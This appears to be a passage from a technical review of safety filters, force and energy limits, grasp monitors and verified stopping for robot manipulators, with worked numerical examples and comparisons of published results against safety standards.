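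Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions*, tested a barrier filter on a soft, air-driven arm that pressed against a flexible plastic plate whose position and stiffness they had measured beforehand. Without the filter, the arm exceeded the force limit by 21%. With the two more permissive of the filter's three settings, the force peaked at 91% and 83% of the limit. With the most cautious setting, the arm never touched the plate, so a filter that is too conservative makes a force limit act as a no-collision rule.

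The barrier covered only the tip of the arm, and in some tests other parts of the arm touched the plate. With very permissive settings, the arm could also break the limit, probably because it moved too far between two control steps.

### A force barrier for smoothed contact

Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, put the barrier on the force itself. They start from a standard contact model with a gap φ between two objects and a contact force γ. Neither can be negative, and their product is zero, so there is either a gap or a force. The force therefore changes abruptly at touch, and a quadratic program can't use its slope there. The smoothed model replaces the zero with a small positive number κ:

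γφ = κ

Now a weak force acts across a small gap and grows steadily as the gap closes. With κ = 10⁻⁴ (force in newtons, distance in metres), the force is 0.1 newtons at a gap of 1 mm and 0.25 newtons at 0.4 mm. With κ = 10⁻⁶, the force reaches 0.25 newtons only at 0.004 mm, which is much closer to real contact.

The barrier is h = γ_max − γ. At each step, the filter simulates the contact force that the proposed action would cause and calculates how much that force would change if the action changed slightly. This gives a linear prediction ĥ of the next barrier value. A quadratic program then finds the smallest correction to the action that satisfies the discrete-time barrier condition, ĥₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − η)hₖ.

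Lee and colleagues ran a one-dimensional test in which a vertical force acts on a box resting on a flat surface, and the contact force must stay below 0.25 newtons. They tried four values of κ. Only an intermediate value, κ = 10⁻⁴, kept the force within the limit, even though smaller values made the linear prediction more accurate.

The true margin is the predicted margin minus the model's overestimate. The filter lets the robot go up to the limit, where the predicted margin is close to zero. If one model predicts a margin of 0.002 newtons and overestimates by 0.001, the true margin is 0.001 newtons and the limit holds. A second model is five times as accurate, overestimating by 0.0002 newtons, but it predicts a margin of 0.0001. Its true margin is −0.0001 newtons, so the robot breaks the limit.

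The predicted margin changes with κ because κ also affects where the robot ends up. The force is κ divided by the gap, so at κ = 10⁻⁴ and a gap of 0.5 mm, it is 0.2 newtons. Halving κ at the same gap reduces the force to 0.1 newtons. But changing κ also changes which actions the filter permits, and the objects may end up closer together. If the gap shrinks to 0.19 mm, the force rises to 0.26 newtons. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a robot at the limit, a smaller κ reduces the margin whenever the gap shrinks by a larger percentage than κ does.

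No single value of κ suits every task either. In a later sweep over 20 values, runs with the same box exceeded the force limit at a band of intermediate values but stayed within it at lower and higher ones. Lee and colleagues don't explain why this differs from the earlier result. They recommend choosing κ for each task by simulating short runs near the force limit.

They also add a fixed margin δ to the condition:

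ĥₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − η)hₖ + δ

If the prediction never overestimates the margin by more than δ, the true margin satisfies the original condition and the force stays within the limit. For the box, η is 0.95 and δ is 0.0005 newtons. If the force is now 0.24 newtons, the current margin is 0.01, and the predicted margin must be at least 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.0005 = 0.001. The filter therefore accepts a predicted force of up to 0.249 newtons, and the true force can't exceed 0.2495.

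Lee and colleagues set δ from the errors they observed in simulated runs near the limit, then compared the filters on four simulated systems.

| System | Force limit (N) | Peak without a filter | Peak with the barrier | Peak with the barrier and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on a surface | 0.25 | 0.303 | 0.2502 | 0.2497 |
| Pushing an object across a plane | 0.245 | 0.325 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
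| Tipping a box over | 0.9 | 1.089 | 0.903 | 0.885 |
| Hopping robot | 1.3 | 1.402 | 1.312 | 1.223 |

The ordinary barrier removed most of the excess force and the margin removed the rest. For the first two systems, the remaining excess would be too small to matter much in practice. For the other two, the robot failed to tip the box over and the hopper failed to complete its course with the ordinary barrier, but both succeeded with the margin.

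All of these tests are simulations, and the proof applies to the smoothed model. To extend it to abrupt contact, engineers need a second margin for the difference between the smoothed and abrupt models. Lee and colleagues derive a bound for this margin but don't calculate it for their systems. The bound is the effective mass divided by the time step, multiplied by the range of possible speeds after contact, and it could be large. For a 1 kg hand, a time step of 10 milliseconds and a speed range of 0.1 m/s, it is 10 newtons, which would use up the whole force allowance for most delicate objects.

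### Force limits that tighten on contact

A robot with a force sensor can limit the force without a model of the surface. Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, did this for an arm that learned to plug in industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm. Their controller may command up to 30 newtons along each axis in free space, so the arm can move briskly. As soon as the sensor measures a contact force F, the limit shrinks to

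F_lim = 30 × (c + (1 − c)e^(−F/θ))

where c and θ are constants chosen so that the force settles at 5 newtons.

The force limit must not fall too steeply as the measured force rises. Suppose the arm always pushes as hard as the limit allows and the sensor reads the commanded force one step later. With c = 0 and θ = 2.8, a reading of 30 newtons cuts the limit to almost zero. The next reading is almost zero, which restores the limit to 30 newtons, and the arm hammers on the surface. With c = 0.12 and θ = 1.7, the limit goes from 30 newtons to 3.6, 6.8, 4.1 and 6.0, and approaches 5. According to Stranghöner and colleagues, the limit settles like this only if, near 5 newtons, it falls by less than one newton for each additional newton of measured force.

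In 20 trials, the arm pushed against a rigid stop with a target force of 20 newtons. The force settled to within 1 newton of the target after 0.3 seconds on average. The method therefore limits how hard the robot keeps pressing, but not the first impact, which can be over long before the force settles. The limits also apply to each axis separately, so a limit of 5 newtons per axis allows a total force of up to 8.7 newtons.

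The tighter, adaptive limits did not slow the work. When people steered the arm to record demonstrations, they completed every insertion with these limits, in 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 90% in 5.2 seconds with a fixed force limit.

### Limiting the energy before touch

An energy limit addresses the first impact by restricting the robot's speed before it touches anything. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, built one for a robot arm that picks small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open palm. A learned policy outputs a velocity, and the filter keeps the kinetic energy ½mv² below 0.30 joules. They assume a mass of 0.93 kg, so the highest permitted speed is √(2 × 0.30/0.93), or about 0.8 m/s. If the policy's velocity exceeds that speed, the filter scales it down without changing its direction.

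Mulkana and colleagues argue that this also keeps the contact force below 50 newtons, the limit they use for a human hand. That doesn't follow from the energy alone. If the contact behaves like a spring, it stores the energy E = ½kx² when the robot has pressed it in by a distance x, and the force is then F = kx. Eliminating x gives

F = √(2Ek)

The same energy therefore causes a larger force on a stiffer contact. At 0.30 joules, the force reaches 50 newtons when the contact stiffness is 50²/(2 × 0.30), or about 4,200 N/m.

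| Contact stiffness | Peak force at 0.30 J | Highest speed that keeps the force below 50 N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kN/m | 24 N | 1.6 m/s |
| 4.2 kN/m | 50 N | 0.8 m/s |
| 10 kN/m | 77 N | 0.5 m/s |
| 40 kN/m | 155 N | 0.26 m/s |

The robot exerts more force on a hand lying on a table than on one held loosely in the air, because the hand on the table can't move back. The force also depends on the assumed mass. If the moving parts of the arm bring the effective mass to 2 kg, the kinetic energy at 0.8 m/s is 0.64 joules, and the force at a stiffness of 4.2 kN/m rises to about 73 newtons.

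An even more basic gap is that a robot can press hard while standing still. Its kinetic energy is then zero, so the filter permits any force the motors can produce. Zhang and colleagues describe energy tanks, which limit how much energy the controller can put into the contact, and recommend combining such methods with explicit force limits. The force limit is necessary because a hand that presses without moving uses none of the energy in the tank.

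In 360 handovers between the real robot and twelve people, the force on the palm nevertheless stayed below 10 newtons. If the robot had arrived with the full 0.30 joules, a 10-newton peak would imply a contact stiffness of only 170 N/m, so it probably touched the hands much more slowly than the filter allowed. The policy's training may explain the low forces better than the energy limit does. In simulation, a version trained only to reach the hand exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of runs, while the final version, trained to keep the force low and to slow down near the hand, did so in 0.2%. The participants had also been told to be careful, and some moved their hands to help the robot, which missed its target by more than 1 cm in half of 30 separate reaching tests.

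### Limiting outcomes such as dropping

Limits on force and energy don't cover a glass that slips out of a gentle grip. Engineers can instead define failure by its outcome, as in the block and candy-bag experiments, where the robot could touch the objects freely as long as nothing toppled or spilled.

In 400 simulated trials, Shan and colleagues compared their learned risk check with a geometric collision check that had exact information about the scene. Both rejected the same share of actions. The collision check reduced the number of trials with unintended contact from 52 to 11. An object still lost its support and fell in 49 trials, down from 56, compared with 25 under the learned check. Predicted images of the outcome improved the learned check's accuracy by 7.9 percentage points for falls and 2.6 points for contacts, presumably because most collisions can be predicted from the commanded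 path, whereas a slip shows only in what happens to the object.

The largest real-world test of an outcome limit is in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (October 2026). A robot hand with 16 joints had to move a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife or a wineglass to a given position and orientation between its fingers. The hand pointed in six directions, including palm down, where nothing supports the object from below. Failure meant the object was more than 30 cm from the hand, which in practice means the hand had dropped it.

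The filter in this study is a second neural network that adds a correction δ to every action of the learned policy. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward at each step of

1/(1 + w‖δ‖²/16)

until the object falls. An uncorrected step earns 1, a corrected step earns a little less, and a drop ends all further reward. The network therefore learns to make small corrections that keep the object in the hand. The weight w is an input, so an operator can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it. Unlike a filter in the strict sense, the network never tests whether an action is safe and has no fallback policy with a proven effect, so the evidence for it is empirical.

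The real hand attempted 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours, with 1,200 for each combination of policy and filter. One policy received the object's position from a motion-capture system, and the other used only a depth camera on the wrist.

| Policy | Filter | Drops in 1,200 goals | Goals reached | Goals reached with stricter accuracy | Average time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | no | 16 | 95.2% | 75.6% | 334 s |
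| Motion capture | yes | 4 | 91.5% | 67.2% | 465 s |
| Wrist camera | no | 88 | 71.8% | 38.3% | 228 s |
| Wrist camera | yes | 46 | 66.7% | 31.8% | 354 s |

Each run lasted 500 seconds, so the last column counts a run without a drop as 500. The filter made drops much rarer, but moderately fewer goals were reached. Whether this is a good trade depends on the object. It probably is for a wineglass, but with the camera the filter reduced wineglass drops only from 51 to 40, while drops of the other three objects together fell from 37 to 6. The camera-based policy had trouble judging the positions of the wineglass and the knife, which may partly explain the difference, although the filter worked well on the knife.

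The researchers also compared the filter with two learned HJ filters in simulation, using the rubber duck and exact position data. One was least-restrictive, and the other searched for the closest action that satisfied a discrete-time barrier condition. The table shows the barrier filter at the setting whose drop rate was closest to the correction network's.

| Filter | Goals with a drop | Goals reached |
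|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 92.1% |
| Correction network | 4.5% | 91.3% |
| HJ filter with barrier condition | 4.8% | 82.0% |
| Least-restrictive HJ filter | 8.2% | 79.3% |

The researchers noticed that many drops came without warning. An object in an apparently stable grip could slip after a barely visible change in finger motion. They suggest this favours a network that slightly corrects every action over filters that must first recognise that an action is dangerous. The comparison covers one object, and the two types of filter used different training algorithms, so part of the gap may come from training.

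The correction network needs retraining for each object and each policy, and it can lower the success rate outside its training conditions. The filter had been trained only on objects already in the hand. When the hand had to pick up a duck from a table and set it upright, it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials without the filter and 3 of 10 with it.

### What force and touch sensing add to a monitor

A force sensor in the wrist can distinguish a cloth resting on a table from one pressed against it with 50 newtons, but a monitor that only has camera images can't. Zhang and colleagues note that force sensing, combined with other sensors, can show when contact begins and whether an object is sticking or slipping. The robot can then slow down or realign before the force builds up. Touch sensors in the fingertips can measure how hard each finger presses and how strongly the object pulls sideways. The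 ratio of the sideways force to the pressing force shows how much friction the grip is using, but the robot still has to estimate the friction coefficient, which is the ratio above which the object slips.

Force data are less helpful before contact, when there is no contact force to measure. In *ContactGuard*, Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) gave a grasp monitor the robot's joint positions and motor efforts as well as camera images. The monitor became slightly worse at separating good grasps from bad ones on all four tasks. They caution that a better way of combining the data, or more data, might change this.

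### Judging a grasp before the gripper closes

ContactGuard is a monitor that raises its alarm before the robot touches the object. It scans the policy's planned actions for the command that closes the gripper. Half a second before the gripper is due to close, it uses a world model to predict what the scene will look like half a second after closing. A simple classifier, trained on about 250 labelled attempts per task, uses this prediction to estimate the probability that the grasp will fail. If the probability is too high, the robot stops with its gripper open. The whole check takes 22 milliseconds.

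Zheng and colleagues tested the monitor with 50 grasps per task on a real robot. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds and then continued, so they could see whether the grasp would have failed. About half of the grasps failed, far more than anyone would accept in a home. The last column shows what the monitor's error rates would mean for a policy that fails in only 10% of its grasps.

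| Object | Failures caught | Good grasps stopped | Share of alarms that would be false if 10% of grasps failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 88% | 8% | 45% |
| Box | 100% | 25% | 69% |
| Pencil | 86% | 11% | 53% |
| Towel | 76% | 4% | 32% |

A false alarm does little harm here, because the robot hasn't touched anything and can try again. But ContactGuard has no recovery behaviour, so another system has to choose the next attempt. ContactGuard also needs a clear signal that contact is about to happen. In grasping, the command to close the gripper provides that signal, but wiping or pushing would need a different one.

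The prediction was more accurate on every task than a classifier that saw only the scene before the grasp. FAIL-Detect, which looks for unfamiliar scenes, had an AUROC of 0.28 on the box, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. In simulated trials by Shan and colleagues, 15.3% of trials remained hazardous with a monitor modelled on ContactGuard, compared with 10.8% with their own check. On the real arm, 11 of 60 runs were hazardous with the ContactGuard-style monitor, compared with 6 with their own check and 19 with a collision check based on depth images.

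### When an alarm comes too late, and when stopping is enough

A monitor triggered by contact has very little time to act before the force peaks. In the spring model, the peak comes after (π/2)√(m/k) seconds. For a mass of 0.93 kg, that is 23 milliseconds at a stiffness of 4.2 kN/m and 8 milliseconds at 40 kN/m. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so the peak can pass between two images. A fast force sensor may register the impact as it begins, but the arm can't brake in a few milliseconds, so the robot has to be slow or soft enough before it touches anything.

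Slips are also fast. A glass that has left the fingers falls 20 cm in 0.2 seconds, and stopping the hand doesn't catch it. An alarm at the first sign of slipping is more useful, provided the robot responds by gripping harder. A protective stop can cause a drop. When a robot lowers the 300-gram glass at constant speed, each finger needs to press with 3.7 newtons. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s², the fingers also have to slow the glass, and each needs 4.4 newtons. A grip of 4 newtons per finger, which held the glass securely before the stop, would lose it.

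Stopping works well when the force builds up slowly and the robot can safely stay where it is. If the hand moves at speed v against something with stiffness k, the force grows at rate kv. When a robot pulls on a jammed drawer at 2 cm/s, with a controller that yields like a spring of 500 N/m, the force grows by 10 newtons per second. If the alarm comes at 20 newtons and the stop takes 0.3 seconds, the force reaches at most 23 newtons, which doesn't damage the drawer or its handle, and the robot can let go. With a stiffness of 5,000 N/m and a speed of 20 cm/s, the force would grow by 1,000 newtons per second, and the handle might come off before the arm stopped.

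Slow wiping is similarly forgiving. If the cloth catches on something, the force rises gradually, and an arm that stops with the cloth pressed lightly against the table does no damage. The arm can also easily stop in time for obstacles. At 10 cm/s, with a 0.3-second delay before braking, the hand stops within about 3 cm.

### The approaches task by task

The table compares a filter with a monitor that triggers a protective stop.

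| Task | What a filter needs to know | How the filter fails | What a monitor needs | How the monitor and stop fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table | where the surface is and how stiff it is, or the measured force | presses too hard on a stiff surface, or never touches it | the normal range of forces | seldom, if the hand moves slowly; a fast hand hits before the alarm |
| Opening a drawer | which way it slides and how much force the handle can bear | refuses to pull a stiff drawer, or breaks a weak handle | how quickly the force normally rises | the force rises too fast for the stop |
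| Picking up a glass | its position, weight, strength and friction | the glass slips or cracks because an estimate was wrong | examples of failed grasps, or fingertip sensors | misses a bad grasp, or braking makes the glass slip |
| Turning an object in the fingers | the object's position and how its contacts behave | a sudden slip, or corrections that block an unfamiliar task | a sign of slipping before the object comes loose | the object falls although the fingers have stopped |
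| Pouring a drink | the fill level and how the liquid moves | spills when the liquid moves differently from the model | the level in the cup, or its weight | the liquid keeps flowing after the arm stops |
| Lifting an open bag | how this kind of bag moves and what a spill looks like | misjudges a stiffer or unfamiliar bag | a sign of spilling before anything falls out | the contents are already falling |
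| Taking an object from a person's palm | the arm's effective mass, the stiffness of the contact, and whether the hand can move away | too much force on a hand that lies on a table | a fast force sensor | the impact is over before the stop, or the stopped arm keeps pressing |

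## Combining filters, monitors and verified stops

Nobody can compute the best evasive action in every state for a seven-joint arm and the objects it handles. A detect-then-stop monitor avoids that computation, but its stop may come too late or cause harm itself. An intermediate design relies on one simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill, and carries out the policy's action only if the manoeuvre would still work afterwards. The wheeled robot that explored an unmapped building worked this way and could always brake on floor it had already seen.

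### One control cycle with a backup

Engineers choose the manoeuvre, called the backup policy, in advance. They also choose a terminal set, a small safe set in which the backup can keep the robot for ever. For an arm, the backup might be to brake along the planned path, and the terminal set might contain all postures in which the arm stands still and touches nothing. Each control cycle then has four steps:

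1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter simulates the robot carrying out that action for one cycle and then following the backup.
3. It checks that the simulated path avoids the failure set and ends in the terminal set.
4. If the path passes, the robot carries out the action and the filter stores the backup. Otherwise the robot follows the backup stored in the previous cycle.

The robot always has a fallback path that the filter has already checked. The filter simulates one path per cycle instead of solving for every state, so it can handle robots with many state variables.

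How much the filter restricts the robot depends on the backup. When the gripper moves at 0.5 m/s with a 10-millisecond cycle and a backup that brakes at 2 m/s², the filter intervenes about 6.75 cm from the glass. If the backup brakes at only 1 m/s², perhaps to protect a full cup, the filter intervenes at 13 cm.

### Backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods, including model predictive shielding, which the four steps describe. A backup CBF simulates the backup from the current state and uses the smallest margin along that path as its barrier function h. A quadratic program then finds the closest permitted action, as in any barrier filter. For the gripper with full braking as its backup, h is again d − v²/(2a).

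The third method, gatekeeper, searches for the longest time the robot could follow its policy before switching to the backup. This helps when the backup won't work now but will work later. Suppose an arm has to carry a hot pan across a gap between the stove and the table, and its backup is to set the pan down within two seconds. In the middle of the gap, no surface is close enough, so model predictive shielding keeps the arm on the stove side. Gatekeeper allows the crossing because it simulates the arm carrying the pan all the way across and then setting it down on the table.

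While the robot is over the gap, however, the only checked option is to finish the crossing as simulated, so gatekeeper must predict the policy's actions until the crossing ends. A VLA's later actions depend on camera images that don't exist yet. The filter can check a chunk of actions that the VLA has already produced, but 16 actions at 20 per second cover only 0.8 seconds. Predicting further ahead requires a world model, which introduces its own errors.

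Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy's action unchanged wherever model predictive shielding does. Gatekeeper also leaves it unchanged wherever a backup CBF does, except possibly at the edge of the region where the CBF doesn't intervene. They tested all three methods in simulation. In one task, a robot had to get through a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup plan was to hide in a side pocket. In the other task, a car drove along a clear lane, and the backup plan was to change to an empty lane.

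| Method | What it decides in each cycle | Time the policy's action stayed unchanged, corridor | Corridor goal reached | Time unchanged, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | the closest permitted action | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | policy or backup | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | how long the policy may continue | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

The figures are averages over five trials. The first two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket. All three methods depend on the backup and on the model used to simulate it. Gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding if its search horizon is too short.

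### When a stop is a poor backup

Stopping is the easiest backup to verify, but it can leave the robot stuck. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) measured this in *X-Safe* on a simulated Franka arm that had to take a can out of a cluttered bin. Their filter samples joint positions in a region around the arm's current posture, checks them for collisions in a simulator, and removes the parts of the region where it finds any. It then shortens any action that would leave the remaining region. If that region doesn't pass a statistical test in time, a fallback steers the arm towards the region's centre.

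| Filter | Tasks completed | Time steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| RAIL, an earlier reachability filter | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

The fallback ran in only 4% of time steps, but when Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with a plain stop, task success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

Steering away from obstacles can also interfere with the task. On a real arm with an obstacle in its path, the policy hit something in all 25 runs without the filter and in none with it. However, the filter reduced task success from 52% to 44% and increased the time for successful runs from 54 to 97 seconds. Most of the remaining failures were loops in which the fallback pushed the arm away from the obstacle and the policy pushed it back.

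The guarantee is that, with high confidence, at most 2% of the region collides with something. A policy that happens to steer towards that 2% could collide more often. The method also assumes that nearby objects hardly move.

### Verified stops near people

A household robot may have to touch a person who is moving. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter for such cases called SARA shield. About 167 times a second, the filter plans one more step of the intended movement, followed by braking along the same path. It then computes all the space that each part of the arm and each part of the person could occupy before the arm stops. The calculation assumes that people may move in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s, and it accounts for measurement error and delay.

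If the two spaces don't overlap, no contact is possible and the step passes. If they do, the filter checks whether contact could injure the person, which depends on whether the arm could clamp a body part or only knock it aside. Clamping requires a second surface, such as a table, a wall or another part of the arm. The filter rules out clamping if the person can't reach that surface in time, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the surface. In all other cases it assumes that the arm could clamp the person.

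The filter then compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact. For a hand and a sharp edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free to move and 0.02 joules if the arm could clamp it. With an effective mass of 4.26 kg, which Thumm and colleagues calculated for one of their tests, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.42 and 0.10 m/s. ContactRL's single limit of 0.30 joules would be 15 times too high for a hand clamped under a sharp edge.

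To measure how much each rule slows the robot, the researchers recorded six people doing table-top tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws, then simulated an arm working in the same space.

| Rule | Share of the unrestricted movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop just before any possible contact | 59.2% |
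| Limit the energy, always assuming clamping | 82.3% |
| Limit the energy by type of contact (SARA shield) | 92.6% |

Stopping at the last moment instead of at a fixed distance raised the share by 52 percentage points, and permitting harmless contact added another 33. On the real arm, all 100 force measurements in clamping tests stayed within the limits. The researchers entered the person's position by hand, so these tests confirm the energy calculation but not the perception.

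The proof requires a bound on the error in the person's position, which was measured with a motion-tracking system that few homes would have. It also requires a map of every large surface that could trap someone, and it assumes that the person doesn't strike the arm. The proof covers the impact, which the filter limits, but not the squeezing that may follow. A monitor ends the squeezing by using a force sensor on the arm to trigger a reaction within 100 milliseconds.

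SARA shield checks only what happens to people, so it would allow a stop that spills a drink. To prevent spills, engineers would have to add the liquid to the simulation and require the cup to end level and still.

### Giving the monitor the filter's assumptions to check

A filter can enforce a constraint only if engineers can model it, and its guarantee fails if the model is wrong. Some monitors already check whether the model still fits. An alarm from the sequential barrier test, for example, means that a learned barrier no longer matches the arm's motion.

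For the gripper, the division of labour might look like this:

| What the filter assumes | What a monitor can compare | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The arm can brake at 1.5 m/s² or more | commanded and measured braking | reduce speed and widen the filter's bound |
| Positions are accurate to 2 cm | the views of two cameras | slow down and look again |
| The map contains every obstacle | measured contact and the map | back away along the path just travelled |
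| The load stays in the grip | sideways and pressing force at the fingertips | grip harder, then set the load down |

The response to a monitor's alarm must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If the camera image is frozen, a retreat that relies on the camera is no safer than the original movement.

Some assumptions also stay untested until the robot depends on them. While the gripper moves at a steady speed, no measurement shows how well it can brake. If the filter assumes 2 m/s² and the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², the monitor can't detect this until the gripper starts to brake 6.25 cm from the glass, when a collision is already unavoidable. A brake test in free space before each task would reveal the fault in time.

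Sun and colleagues have proposed, but not yet built, another layer for humanoid robots. If their monitor detects that an emergency stop would fail from the current state, a recovery policy could first steer the robot to a state where the stop would work.

### When two failure rates multiply

Suppose a filter fails to prevent 1% of hazards and a monitor fails to catch 5% of hazards in time. Out of 100,000 hazards, the filter misses 1,000. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the filter's, the monitor misses 5% of those 1,000, so 50 hazards get past both, a combined rate of 1% × 5% = 0.05%.

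Now suppose that the filter and the monitor use the same cameras, and that in 500 of the 100,000 hazards the cameras don't show the dangerous object, perhaps because it is made of clear glass. Both miss all 500. If their overall miss rates are the same as before, the filter misses 500 of the other 99,500 hazards and the monitor misses 4,500. If those misses are unrelated, both miss about 23 of the same hazards (500 × 4,500/99,500). The total missed by both is then about 523, more than ten times the number we got by multiplying the miss rates.

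A better monitor would hardly help, because halving its 4,500 other misses would reduce the total only from 523 to 511. A sensor that doesn't rely on light, such as a force sensor in the wrist, could help much more if it reacts before the damage occurs.

Engineers therefore need to know how often the monitor misses the hazards that the filter has missed. In the example this rate is 52%, although the monitor misses only 5% of all hazards. Until someone has measured this rate, engineers can't claim a combined miss rate below the filter's own 1%.

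A shared world model causes the same problem. In the maze tests by Mootz and colleagues, the ordinary latent had lost almost all information about the block, so a monitor using the same latent would have had as little information about it as the filter did. But sharing a model can also make a guard more accurate. Shan and colleagues used the policy's own video model to predict the outcome of each action. Their risk check reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% with this model, compared with 87.6% with a separately trained model of the same design. The separate model could still be the better second layer if it fails in different situations from the policy's model, but they didn't test this.

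Combining safeguards helps most when they respond to different signs of failure, as the two parts of Agia's Sentinel do. Gao and colleagues recommend testing safeguards together as well as individually, because one fault can disable several of them.

### How functional safety standards treat both guards

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, relate filters to the standards in this field. The standards don't ask for zero risk. They require manufacturers to show that they have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level, which Hess and colleagues write as a product:

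risk = R × P(critical event | hazardous behaviour) × P(no control | critical event) × P(severe harm | no control)

R is the rate of hazardous behaviour. These factors can be multiplied even if they are related, because each probability applies only to the cases left by the previous factor.

Suppose a household robot behaves hazardously once in ten hours, a fifth of those cases become critical, and a tenth of uncontrolled critical events cause severe harm. Without a filter or monitor, severe harm occurs about once in 500 hours. A filter that misses 1% of critical events reduces this to once in 50,000 hours. Adding the monitor from the previous example reduces it to once in a million hours if the two fail independently, but only to about once in 96,000 hours if they use the same cameras.

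Filters reduce the third factor, the probability that a critical event gets out of control. Hess and colleagues argue that a perfect filter reduces it to zero, but only if engineers know all the disturbances and measure the state accurately, and they never fully do either. A detect-then-stop monitor acts on the same factor, because the standards define controllability to include detecting a critical condition and moving to a safe one.

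Every such claim holds only within an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the machine is meant to work safely. For a kitchen robot, these might include dry objects under 1 kg and no children within reach. The standards that Hess and colleagues review, mostly for road vehicles, require the machine to detect when it is about to leave this domain and bring itself to a minimal-risk condition. A robot holding a kettle would probably do this by setting the kettle upright on a surface and resting its arm beside it. Gao and colleagues give a similar example with a mug, and add that the robot needs a suitable surface and a clear path to it. Before the robot resumes work, it also has to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable.

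A filter can't define the domain or find the hazards. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing, but say nobody has yet measured by how much. Certifying the safe set may take as much work as validating the controller.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. It wasn't written for homes, though its limits for contact with people are the source of many of the numbers in SARA shield. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive still applies in December 2026, and Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it on 20 January 2027. The new regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Whether this includes a network that no longer changes after training is open to interpretation.

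### What a learned filter or monitor would have to show

Developers have to show that a learned filter's fallback works from the states the filter accepts. Tests from random states aren't enough. The tests have to use the policy that the filter will guard, along with policies designed to expose the filter's errors. They also have to cover the whole operational design domain, including the largest loads and the worst lighting.

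Developers of a learned monitor have to show how often it raises the alarm early enough, and how often the stop then succeeds when the robot's hand is empty, holding an object or pressed against something. A low false-alarm rate is not evidence of safety. If the monitor backs up a filter, the developers also need its miss rate on the hazards that the filter misses. An update to the policy can invalidate all of these figures.

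To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 1% of hazards, engineers need 299 staged hazards without a miss. For 0.1% they need 2,995. SIL 2 allows a safety function in constant use less than one dangerous failure per million hours. One robot would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to show that by operation alone. For this reason Hess and colleagues favour proofs where engineers can get them. A realistic safety case for a learned guard would probably combine a proof for a simple stop, separate sensors, and tests of the parts that nobody can prove.

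### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to have tested a safety filter and a detect-then-stop monitor on the same policy and tasks. Comparing results across studies is unreliable because they use different robots, hazards and definitions of failure. A fair test would give both the same sensors and allow them the same number of interruptions, then measure damage, completed tasks and time.

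The experiments by Shan and colleagues come closest, although all the guards they compared check an action before the robot carries it out. In one set of simulated trials, all the guards rejected the same share of the policy's chunks, and each rejection triggered the same short retreat. The table gives the share of the 80 trials in each column that had a hazardous event.

| Guard | Standard scenes | Randomised scenes |
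|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Rejecting chunks at random | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Monitor modelled on ContactGuard | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| Their own risk check | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Perfect detector | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Random rejection barely helped, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right chunks to reject. The perfect detector rejected every hazardous chunk and no safe ones, so it didn't have to match the others' rejection rate. A few trials were still hazardous, probably because of events during the unverified retreats.
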